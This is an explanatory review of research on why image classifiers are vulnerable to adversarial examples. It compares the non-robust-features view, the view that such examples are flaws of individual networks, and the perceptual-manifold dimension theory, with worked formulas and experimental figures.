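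Goh split the photographs into their main directions of variation and found that the fragile directions were each poor predictors of the label. But when he added up all the directions below a certain level of robustness, giving each the sign that matched its slight correlation with the label, the result was a useful but non-robust feature, which largely fits the model.

### Two ways to measure distance

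Ilyas and colleagues developed the idea further with a model in which fragility can vary continuously. Each class is a cloud of points with a normal distribution, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. Both clouds have the same shape, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. The most accurate classifier is

C(x) = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, the classifier measures a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction, using what is called the Mahalanobis distance. The size of the attacker's change is limited by ordinary Euclidean distance. Non-robust features are the directions in which a change can be small in Euclidean distance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

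Suppose an input has two numbers, and the label (±1) sets the sign of each one's mean. The first has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label 84% of the time. The second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, so its sign matches 98% of the time. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and is 98.7% accurate. An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2 cuts that accuracy to 9%, because 0.2 is four standard deviations of the second number.

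The classifier here is based on the exact form of the two distributions, so more training data would not help. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, the extra loss an attacker can cause is smallest when the distributions have equal variance in every direction.

They also worked out what robust training learns. It finds the true centres but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √( Σ/λ + Σ²/4 )

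where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and Σ_r equals Σ. As the budget grows, Σ_r blends with the attacker's round shape, as if the classifier were more uncertain about the fragile number than the data warrant. In the example, setting 1/λ to 0.1 makes the two weights almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy falls to 86%, but it is still 79% under the attack that cut the other classifier to 9%.

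Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy in this way. Ilyas and colleagues give another example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one.

### Why training picks the fragile features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed this last situation for a small neural network. In their model, an image consists of many patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like a cat's ears, while most contain only a weak, non-robust feature that looks like noise. Li and Li proved that a network could fit the training images perfectly using either kind of feature, but they still had to show which solution training finds.

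The network has two layers, and its filters start with small random weights. Each filter soon becomes roughly A times the robust feature plus B times the fragile one. Early in training, the two amounts grow like this:

A ← A + c · A² · (sum of cubed strengths over the robust patches)

B ← B + c · B² · (sum of cubed strengths over the fragile patches)

with c a small constant. In one of their simulations, an image had one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen fragile patches of strength 1. The sums are then 2³ = 8 and 15 × 1³ = 15. Because each amount grows in proportion to its own square, a modest lead turns into a runaway one, and B becomes large while A has hardly moved. The network now classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero, and learning stops.

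The resulting network classifies new images almost perfectly but gets almost all attacked ones wrong. The attack in the proof replaces the fragile feature of one class with that of another, without using the network's weights. The same change would therefore fool any network that had learned these features, which fits the explanation of transfer above.

Adversarial training starts the same way. But once B is large, the attacker can erase the non-robust feature completely, because the attack budget is at least as large as the feature's strength. B then stops growing. The attacker can only weaken the robust feature, so A keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, this change came around step 150 of 1,000. Li and Li also tracked training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using images rebuilt with standard and robust networks to represent the two kinds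 of feature. Standard training mostly learned non-robust features.

The theorem assumes rather than proves that fragile features in the images are individually weak but so numerous that together they outweigh the robust feature. It also keeps the two kinds of feature in separate patches and covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack. Within those limits, it shows that standard training picks fragile features even when a network could be accurate without them, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues they are necessary for accuracy. Without the fragile patches, the robust feature would be the only useful one left to learn, so this model also predicts that removing the fragile features should make networks robust.

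### When fragile features help and when they mislead

The experiments above used everyday photographs, but Mouton and colleagues built random-label datasets from five collections of medical images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and found useful non-robust features in all of them. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues didn't use fixed labels, so Goh's objection applies, and part of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

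The researchers also found that networks with standard training beat adversarially trained ones on ordinary test images from every dataset. When they degraded the images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar effects, the order reversed on every dataset except the pneumonia X-rays. On the degraded tissue slides, standard training scored 24.89% and adversarial training 45.78%. On the degraded retinal scans, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. Relying on fragile features can therefore hurt performance even when nobody is trying to fool the network.

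Fragile features may also mislead a network on unaltered images. By definition, a fragile feature only has to agree with the label on average, so it can be wrong for many individual photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The standard network alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the robust network alone on 2,140 (4.28%). Across other network designs and budgets, the share that only the robust network got right stayed between about 3% and 5%.

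Zhang and colleagues suspected that fine detail was misleading the standard network on those 2,140 images. When they filtered the detail out, the network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But the same detail produced the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time when pasted onto other photographs, so its effect depends on the rest of the image. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the set but added 873 new ones, so the total hardly changed.

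The 31.8% figure calls for some caution because the researchers picked images that the standard network got wrong. Its score therefore started at zero, and any change to the images could only raise it. Two networks with the same training also disagree on some borderline photographs, and small edits would change how a network classifies some of those too. Comparing two standard networks would show how much of the effect is specific to non-robust features. Still, the turnover under cropping suggests that one can't clean a dataset by finding and removing the misleading photographs.

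### What a partial removal would do

If the weakness lies in the data, removing the non-robust features should eliminate it. On this view, the simplest explanation for the failures at 8/255 is that the removal was incomplete, and Ilyas and colleagues claimed only to approximate it. The model with 10,000 weak features can be extended to show how much a small remainder matters.

Suppose a filter reduces the mean of each weak feature in the training data from 0.03 to some smaller value m, while the test inputs stay as they were. The most accurate classifier for the filtered data adds up the evidence as

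score = 2.94 · sign(x₁) + 2m · (sum of the weak features)

where 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, the odds that the robust feature is right. The normal distribution then gives the robust accuracy on unfiltered test inputs:

| Mean left in the training data | Budget 0.04 | Budget 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (nothing removed) | 29% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 (two-thirds removed) | 65% | 6% |
| 0.003 (nine-tenths removed) | 95% | 92% |
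| 0 (all removed) | 95% | 95% |

With two-thirds of the signal removed, the classifier is much more robust at the smaller perturbation budget but has almost no robustness at the larger one. Networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern, with real protection at 3/255 and almost none at 8/255. The similarity shows that leftover signal could produce this pattern, but it doesn't establish that leftover signal caused it in those networks.

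Crawford and colleagues checked for remaining non-robust features by reconstructing the images again with the network trained on the robustified dataset. When a robust network guides the reconstruction, the starting picture comes to resemble the target image. With the new network, the pictures mostly still looked like their starting points, as they do with an ordinary network. This is a visual comparison of sample images, but it suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features.

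On this view, adversarial examples persist because robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones. For example, a model trained in the standard way on images that keep a dog's ear may still learn a faint pattern within the ear that predicts "dog" as well as the ear's shape does.

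## The view that some adversarial examples are flaws of one network

In 2019, Nakkiran argued that adversarial examples have another cause besides fragile patterns in the data. If he is right, removing those patterns completely may not end the problem. He built adversarial examples that fool one trained network, have almost no effect on other networks of the same design, and don't help a new network classify real photographs. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

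He didn't dispute the relabelling experiment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that he was sceptical at first, but wrote his own version and found the effect easy to reproduce. He claimed that whether an attack uses a pattern in the data depends on how the attacker searches.

### An attack that works on only one network

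If an attacker wants a network to label a photograph of a dog "plane", PGD will probably make the photograph slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against blue sky. Other networks that associate blue with planes will respond to the change too. Nakkiran thinks of each PGD step as partly following patterns in the data, such as blueness, and partly exploiting quirks of the particular network's weights. He wanted an attack that used only the quirks.

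He therefore trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights, and had the attack minimize

loss(f, x, "plane") + average over i of loss(f_i, x, "dog")

where f is the network under attack and f_1 to f_10 are the others. Making the picture bluer lowers the first term but raises the second, because the ten networks also move towards "plane". The search does best with changes that affect f alone.

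The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how often a ResNet-18 that was not among the ten gave the same wrong answer on the attack's images.

| Attack | Budget | Success | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD | Euclidean 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | Euclidean 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

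Nakkiran then built adversarial datasets in which he labelled each image with the class after its true class in the list. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% of real test photographs correctly. A network trained on his own images classified only 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations.

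The method itself partly causes this result. The second term of the loss rewards any change that makes the ten networks more confident of "dog", so the finished images may contain extra dog patterns, which count against the right answer when the labels are fixed. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random labels, which should make patterns from the original class matter much less. Accuracy was 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% for images from the ordinary attack. So the perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

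### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also described a dataset in which, he argues, no direction is fragile. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), except for noise that shifts each value by up to 0.1. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can tell the two colours apart perfectly, even when an attacker can shift every value by up to 0.9.

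He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but by the time it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per value was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. He argues that the network first learns the difference in colour and then has to fit about a thousand wrong labels. The mislabelled images look almost the same as correctly labelled ones, so the network's output has to change sharply over very short distances.

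Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even this dataset has non-robust features. One is a function that outputs the correct colour for every image the data can contain and the opposite colour for all other images. It predicts the label as well as the true colour does, but a tiny change that moves an image outside the range of the data reverses its output. One can build such a function for any dataset, which is why Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous. Taken literally, the definition also means that nobody could remove all non-robust features from a dataset.

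The link between wrong labels and fragility has some theory behind it. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) found that any method that fits noisy labels exactly must have abundant adversarial examples as the data grow. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, worked out how much data is enough:

m ≥ (8N/η) · log(2N/δ)

Here m is the number of training examples, η is the share of wrong labels, and N is the number of balls, each with a radius of half the attack budget, needed to cover all possible inputs. With probability 1 − δ, any classifier that fits every label is then vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. This is because, with so many examples, each of the most crowded balls contains a mislabelled one, which an attacker can reach from any other input in the ball.

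But N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need about 10^784 images to explain an effect that already appears with 50,000 handwritten digits. The theorem can't explain the black and white squares either, since covering the noise around one colour at a budget of 0.01 takes 20^3,072 balls. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that, for some data, a classifier can fit an exponentially large number of noisy labels and stay robust. The fragility of the squares must therefore depend on how neural networks fit wrong labels, not just on the fact that they do.

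It is also unclear how much wrong labels matter for real photographs. In experiments by Paleka and Sanyal, mistakes by human labellers did less harm to robustness than random mistakes at the same rate.

### How Ilyas and colleagues replied

A footnote in the paper by Ilyas and colleagues had already cited Nakkiran's examples as a case that doesn't involve non-robust features, so they had little to concede. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had never claimed that adversarial examples can't be bugs, only that fixing the bugs won't be enough. They also said that networks trained on the squares stay robust if either the wrong labels or the overfitting is removed.

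They had already found a link between how well adversarial examples transfer and how much a network learns from relabelled images. They even counted the new attack as support, because Nakkiran's examples hardly transfer and a network trained on them learns almost nothing.

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that ordinary attacks must contain more than a trace of non-robust features, because networks trained on their fixed-label images followed the faint patterns more often than the visible content. Which one networks follow more often depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's test of ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network followed the visible content 40.4% of the time and the faint patterns 23.7%. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the order reversed, with 33.2% for the faint patterns and 27.3% for the visible content. Even 23.7% is more than twice chance, so ordinary attacks do change useful patterns.

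Both sides therefore accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. What they left open was how common each kind is in ordinary attacks.

### Measuring the mix

Crawford and colleagues tried to answer this in 2026 with an ensemble of four networks that had the same design and training as the network under attack but different random starting weights. An attack that changes a pattern all such networks learn from the data should also change the ensemble's answer, while an attack that exploits a chance flaw in one network should hardly change it.

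To measure the reaction, they average the class probabilities from the four networks and compare the averages before and after the attack. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as the sets diverge. They then divide by the distance that normally separates the two classes:

score = JS( F(x), F(x_adv) ) / (average JS between ordinary images of the two classes)

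where F is the ensemble's average output. A score near 0 indicates a bug. A score near 1 means that the ensemble's output changed as much as it would between, say, an ordinary dog and an ordinary cat.

Suppose there are two classes, and the ensemble normally gives the right one, "dog", a probability of 99%. An attack that lowers this to 90% scores about 0.19, even though the ensemble still gives "dog" a much higher probability than the other class. To score below 0.10, the attack must leave "dog" above about 95%, so a cut-off of 0.10 is fairly strict.

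The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

| Budget | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

On the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget look like bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often requires a smaller change to the input than exploiting a feature, and that PGD tends to exploit features once the budget is large enough. Training shapes the loss mainly around predictive patterns, so the gradient tends to point towards them.

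Nakkiran's attack found a bug for nearly every image at 8/255 because it was designed to find them. The table shows only what an ordinary attack happens to find, so the 0.2% doesn't mean that bugs are rare at that budget.

With adversarial training, the same pattern appears at larger budgets. Crawford and colleagues describe the resulting networks as strikingly resilient to bugs, but that seems too strong for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, about 38% of test images were misclassified under attack, and more than a third of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. Those low-scoring attacks account for roughly one test image in seven. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the share at 8/255 was only 9.4%, which fits their description better.

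They also checked the measure without using other networks. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to use patterns that survive such changes. They then applied the same changes to adversarial images made with a budget of 16/255. Images from ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. The changes undid most of the bugs made with Nakkiran's method, returning 85.7% of the images to the correct label and leaving only 3.9% with the attacker's label.

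### Flat minima

This fragility suggested that bugs sit in narrow dips of the loss. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around sample images and found that the dip around a low-scoring adversarial example was much sharper than the one around an ordinary photograph. The dips around high-scoring adversarial examples were about as wide as those around ordinary photographs.

A training method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) discourages a related kind of sharpness. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change to the weights themselves:

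min over w of E[ max over ‖e‖ ≤ r of loss(w + e, x, y) ]

Here w is the weights, e is the change to them, and r is the largest allowed size of that change. The formula is like that of adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the image.

SAM gives some protection against attacks even though the network trains only on unaltered images. In one comparison in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% at a small Euclidean budget of 32/255. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 57.5% under the same attack but only 64.2% on unaltered images.

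Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM makes networks rely more on robust features. They prove this for a model with one robust feature and many weak ones, similar to the model of Tsipras and colleagues. But in their model, SAM multiplies the relative weight of the robust feature by only about 1 + (2/3)r², an increase of less than 1% when r = 0.1. Adversarial training doubles that weight when the attack budget is half the mean of a weak feature. The formula holds only for small r, and so small a shift is unlikely to explain the jump from 3.4% to 25.4%.

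Crawford and colleagues propose that SAM removes bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. To test this, they used the ensemble's gradients to search for the smallest change that fools a network. Following these gradients mainly changes patterns the networks share. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change averaged 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255) for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 (13/255) for adversarial training.

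Their other figures support the same conclusion. Multiplying the share of images misclassified under attack by the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 gives a rough count of each kind of failure per 100 test images:

| Test | Training | Score below 0.10 | Score of 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Standard | 22 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | SAM | 6 | 15 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | Standard | 18 | 34 |
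| SVHN, 3/255 | SAM | 0 | 36 |

The counts are approximate because they include every misclassified image as a successful attack, but the whole improvement comes from a drop in low-scoring failures. If SAM had only made networks more alike, so that the same attacks scored higher, the count of high-scoring failures in the last column would have risen by as much as the low-scoring count fell. SAM also protects only against small perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 but made no difference at 5/255.

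### How far to trust the ensemble

Four networks are a small sample. If an attack changes a real pattern that only one network in five learns, the chance that none of the four has learned it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the attack may then be mistaken for a bug. The threshold for counting an attack as a bug also has no natural value. At 1/255, the share of bugs on the standard network is 64.3% with a threshold of 0.10 but 23.1% with a threshold of 0.01. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of adversarial example probably form a continuous spectrum, and that their assumption may fail where training runs differ a lot.

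Whether an adversarial example fools one network or two also depends on the size of the attack. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured how far an attack has to move an image before each of two networks changes its classification. The average Euclidean distance to the first network's decision boundary was 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were about 0.32 apart. A change slightly longer than 1.64 could therefore fool only the first network, while a longer change in the same direction would fool both.

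Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found something similar with attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network. The resulting examples hardly transferred, even to a copy of the same network saved after 80 of its 100 passes through the data. That copy had presumably learned most of the same patterns. Some of the apparent bugs at 1/255 may therefore be features that the attack has only partly changed. This can't explain Nakkiran's examples, which barely transfer even at 8/255.

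A more basic problem is that transfer is only a proxy for whether an attack changes a feature of the data. An attack can change a predictive pattern and still not transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* gives an artificial example with handwritten 3s and 7s. Two central pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so together they predict the label perfectly. A quadratic model, which can multiply pixel values, learns this rule, but a linear model can't. Changing whether the signs match fools the quadratic model but not the linear one.

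Real networks also differ in what they learn. Waseda and colleagues made adversarial images that pushed a ResNet-18 towards one random class and a VGG-16 towards another. They labelled the images with the VGG-16's target and trained new networks on them. A new VGG-16 reached 71.0% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, about the same as guessing. Researchers who used an ensemble of ResNet-18s to identify bugs might well count such a pattern as a bug of the VGG-16, though it helps another VGG-16 classify real photographs.

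Crawford and colleagues use one design throughout, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that even non-robust networks of similar design don't necessarily share many features. The learning objective also matters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that attacks hardly transfer between networks trained with different objectives.

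The proxy can also fail in the other direction, when networks share a flaw. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that have to represent more classes than they have internal dimensions. The classes share directions inside the network, an arrangement called superposition, so evidence for one class also affects the scores of others. An attacker can make many small changes to unrelated inputs whose side effects add up to a wrong answer.

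In these toy tasks, the input lists the evidence for each class and the true class is the one with the most evidence, so the researchers could check that an attack had not changed the true class. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, how often attacks transferred between networks depended on how correlated the inputs were. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations led the networks to arrange their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. An ensemble would give most of the attacks in the correlated case high scores, even though the weakness comes from how the networks compress their inputs.

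It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlap between classes with the side effects that attacks had on the other classes' scores. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer before the scores had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. In ordinary networks, that layer has far more than ten dimensions. However, strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer.

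A high or low score is therefore evidence of an attack's cause, but not proof. The evidence for bugs is strongest when several tests agree, as with Nakkiran's examples, which don't transfer, aren't useful for training a new network and usually stop working after a small crop or rotation.

### What should remain after the features are gone

On this view, a network trained on images with no useful non-robust features could still be easy to fool, as in the example of the black and white squares. Untrained networks can be vulnerable too. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved that a simple gradient attack on a fully connected network with random weights succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows.

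If this view is right, the adversarial examples that remain should rarely transfer to other networks trained on the same filtered images, and they should be of little use for training new networks. Using SAM or stopping training before the network fits wrong labels should make them rarer.

Bugs alone could explain very low robust accuracy. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255, so if networks trained on filtered images have as many bugs as ordinary ones, an attacker could fool them almost every time even if every non-robust feature had been removed. The 2.0% accuracy that Crawford and colleagues measured on robustified images therefore doesn't by itself show that the removal failed. The ensemble scores are more informative, and at 8/255 most of the successful attacks on their network appeared to change features.

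## The view that each class covers too much of image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, focus on how much of image space each class covers, rather than on what an attack changes in a photograph. They collected images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", and found that these images spread through almost the whole space of possible images. If the "cat" region reaches nearly everywhere, every photograph of a dog is close to some part of it, and a small change is enough to make the network classify the dog as a cat. The features in the training images would then matter much less.

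### Sampling the region for a class

Salvatore and colleagues call this region the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for image x. The set [0, 1]^D is a D-dimensional cube containing every possible image of that size. Almost all of these images look like television static.

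To sample the region for a class c, the researchers started from an image with every pixel value picked at random between 0 and 1. They then ran a search like projected gradient descent (PGD), except that it raised ln p(c | x) and had no perturbation budget, so pixel values only had to stay between 0 and 1. They kept the first image for which p(c | x) passed 0.9.

With a standard network, the finished images still look like static to a person, although the network gives "cat" a probability above 90%.

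### Two measures of dimension

The participation ratio (PR) counts the directions in which a set of samples varies substantially. With λ₁ to λ_D for the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the PR is 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, the PR drops to 18²/90 = 3.6, so directions with little variation add little to it.

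The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN) estimates the dimension d of a set from samples. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. The share of samples whose ratio is below μ is 1 − μ^(−d), so the median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The method fits d to the observed ratios. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with d, so for large d its estimates are only lower bounds.

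Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP scores the similarity between an image and a text, so instead of the 90% rule they required a score of at least 0.6 for a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". For ImageNet, they lowered the probability threshold to 0.8.

| Network | Values per image | PR of the network's region | PR of photographs of one class |
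|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The 2NN estimates show a similar gap on CIFAR-10, with at least 500 dimensions for the standard network and about 20 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers conclude that there are exponentially many images that a network would confidently call a cat but a person would not. They call this mismatch exponential misalignment.

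CLIP's region was just as large for the text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" as for real descriptions, so the measured dimension seems to have little to do with what a class means. The threshold of 0.6 is also far above the score of about 0.3 that photographs typically get for a simple description, so most ordinary photographs of bedrooms lie outside CLIP's region for "a photo of a bedroom".

### From dimension to distance

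To connect dimension with attacks, Salvatore and colleagues calculated how far a random image lies from a region of a given dimension. They modelled the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube. (In ordinary space, an ellipsoid with two dimensions is a flat disc.) The expected squared distance is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

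The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a mean square of 1/6, so each direction adds 1/6, on average, to the squared distance between the random image and the centre of the ellipsoid. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, all of that difference remains, which gives the term (D − d)/6. In the other d directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, but the ellipsoid extends about R towards it, so only the distance beyond R counts.

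For CIFAR-10, the term (D − d)/6 falls from 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060. The other term depends on the size of the ellipsoid. The researchers drew its semi-axes at random between 6 and 30 to match their estimate of the volume of the standard network's region. This makes R about 19.3, so at full dimension the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

Their simulation gave about 50. The formula's estimate is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, but a random image sticks out of the ellipsoid mostly along its short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 52, close to the simulated value.

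Either way, the model doesn't produce small attacks. A budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, or a squared distance of about 3. In the model, giving a region more dimensions can reduce its squared distance to a random image from about 500 to 50, which is still far outside the budget.

A region can also have full dimension and still be far away. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but by the formula it is at a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, which is nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

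### Eighteen networks compared

The main evidence for the theory therefore comes from measurements of real networks. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have regions with fewer dimensions, and that regions with fewer dimensions would lie further from a random image. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to just over 70% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and found both patterns.

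The most robust networks had an average PR of about 250, compared with about 3,060 for the standard network and 10 for photographs. The squared distance from random static to a region was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. The 600 exceeds the average squared distance between two random images, 512, because the search doesn't find the shortest route. On ImageNet, more robust networks also had lower PRs.

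The researchers also looked at individual samples from four of the networks:

| Robust accuracy | PR of the regions | Samples that look like their class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | None |
| 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016 | None |
| 60.0% | 289 and 307 for the recognisable classes | Dog, horse |
| 71.1% | 80 to 140 for the recognisable classes | Deer, dog, horse |

The pattern is striking because the search started from static and used no photographs. Still, the researchers, judging by eye, could recognise only three of the ten classes for the most robust of the four networks. The main directions of variation in robust networks' samples also matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

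The network that resisted attack on 43.2% of the test images fits the theory less well, because its regions still had well over a thousand dimensions. A large gain in robustness apparently doesn't require regions anywhere near as compact as those of photographs.

### How much the starting noise matters

The headline figures depend heavily on where the search starts. A million images of pure static, with no gradient steps at all, would have a PR of about

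D / (1 + D/1,000,000)

or 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. These are almost exactly the figures for the standard networks. The variances match too. Static has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction, and the variances of the standard CIFAR-10 networks' samples cluster around 0.1. The samples have the dimension of static because they are static with a small change.

If nearly every image of static is a short step from "cat", the region for "cat" must pass close to most of the cube. But the PR partly measures how far the search moves, because a short move keeps the spread of the static while a long one can lose it. The correlation between dimension and distance may therefore come largely from the sampling method.

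Starting from photographs would probably give a much lower PR, because an attack within 8/255 can make a standard network classify most photographs as "cat", and the altered photographs would vary in about as few directions as the originals. Salvatore and colleagues checked their distance measurements by starting from photographs, using the region for "truck". Those distances were slightly shorter than those from static and closely tracked them across networks. Static is therefore a reasonable substitute for photographs when measuring distance, but the check didn't cover dimension.

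The 90% threshold may also account for some of the drop in dimension, because robust networks are less confident. They typically give the correct class a probability of only 60–70%, even on test photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. A typical photograph of a cat therefore lies inside a standard network's region for "cat" but outside a robust network's.

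The link between robustness and distance is also hard to interpret as cause and effect. Adversarial training pushes the regions of wrong classes away from photographs by design, so robust accuracy and distance should rise together under any theory. A better test would shrink the regions by some other method and measure robust accuracy. In a related experiment, described in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to keep the internal representations of each class compact and well separated, without using attacked images, and robustness improved. But they tested robustness with random noise and a one-step gradient attack, which is much weaker than AutoAttack.

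Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain why a robust network's whole region contracts. But the view that the weakness lies in the data seems to predict this too. If a network ignores faint patterns, changing them won't raise the probability of "cat" to 90%. The search has to continue until the image contains something larger, such as the outline of an ear, so the samples resemble each other more.

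### Dimension and volume

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has all D dimensions. If a network gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, a small enough change in any direction will leave the probability above 90%. Similarly, every image within 8/255 of a clear photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to people, and those images fill a small 3,072-dimensional cube. A PR of 250 therefore describes a region that is long in some directions and thin in others, rather than perfectly flat like the model's ellipsoid.

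A classifier cannot assign the same image a probability above 90% for two classes, so with ten classes, each covers at most a tenth of the cube on average. But in high dimensions, a region can take up a small share of the volume and still be close to nearly every point in the cube.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved how close. If a region takes up a share v of the cube, the share of the cube within Euclidean distance ε of it is at least

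Φ( Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) · ε )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A region that fills a tenth of the cube lies within 1.44 of 99% of all possible images. Even a region that fills only one part in 150,000 lies within 1.74 of half of them, and that is the Euclidean limit at 8/255. Volume can therefore explain attacks of the right size, which the ellipsoid model couldn't. But the theorem is about images picked at random from the cube, and those are almost all static. Photographs make up so little of the cube that all of them could be exceptions.

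### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Researchers had argued since 2018 that high dimensions make adversarial examples unavoidable. Salvatore and colleagues present their theory as a more practical version of this idea. Training can change the region of image space that each class covers, even though the number of pixels is fixed for a given set of images.

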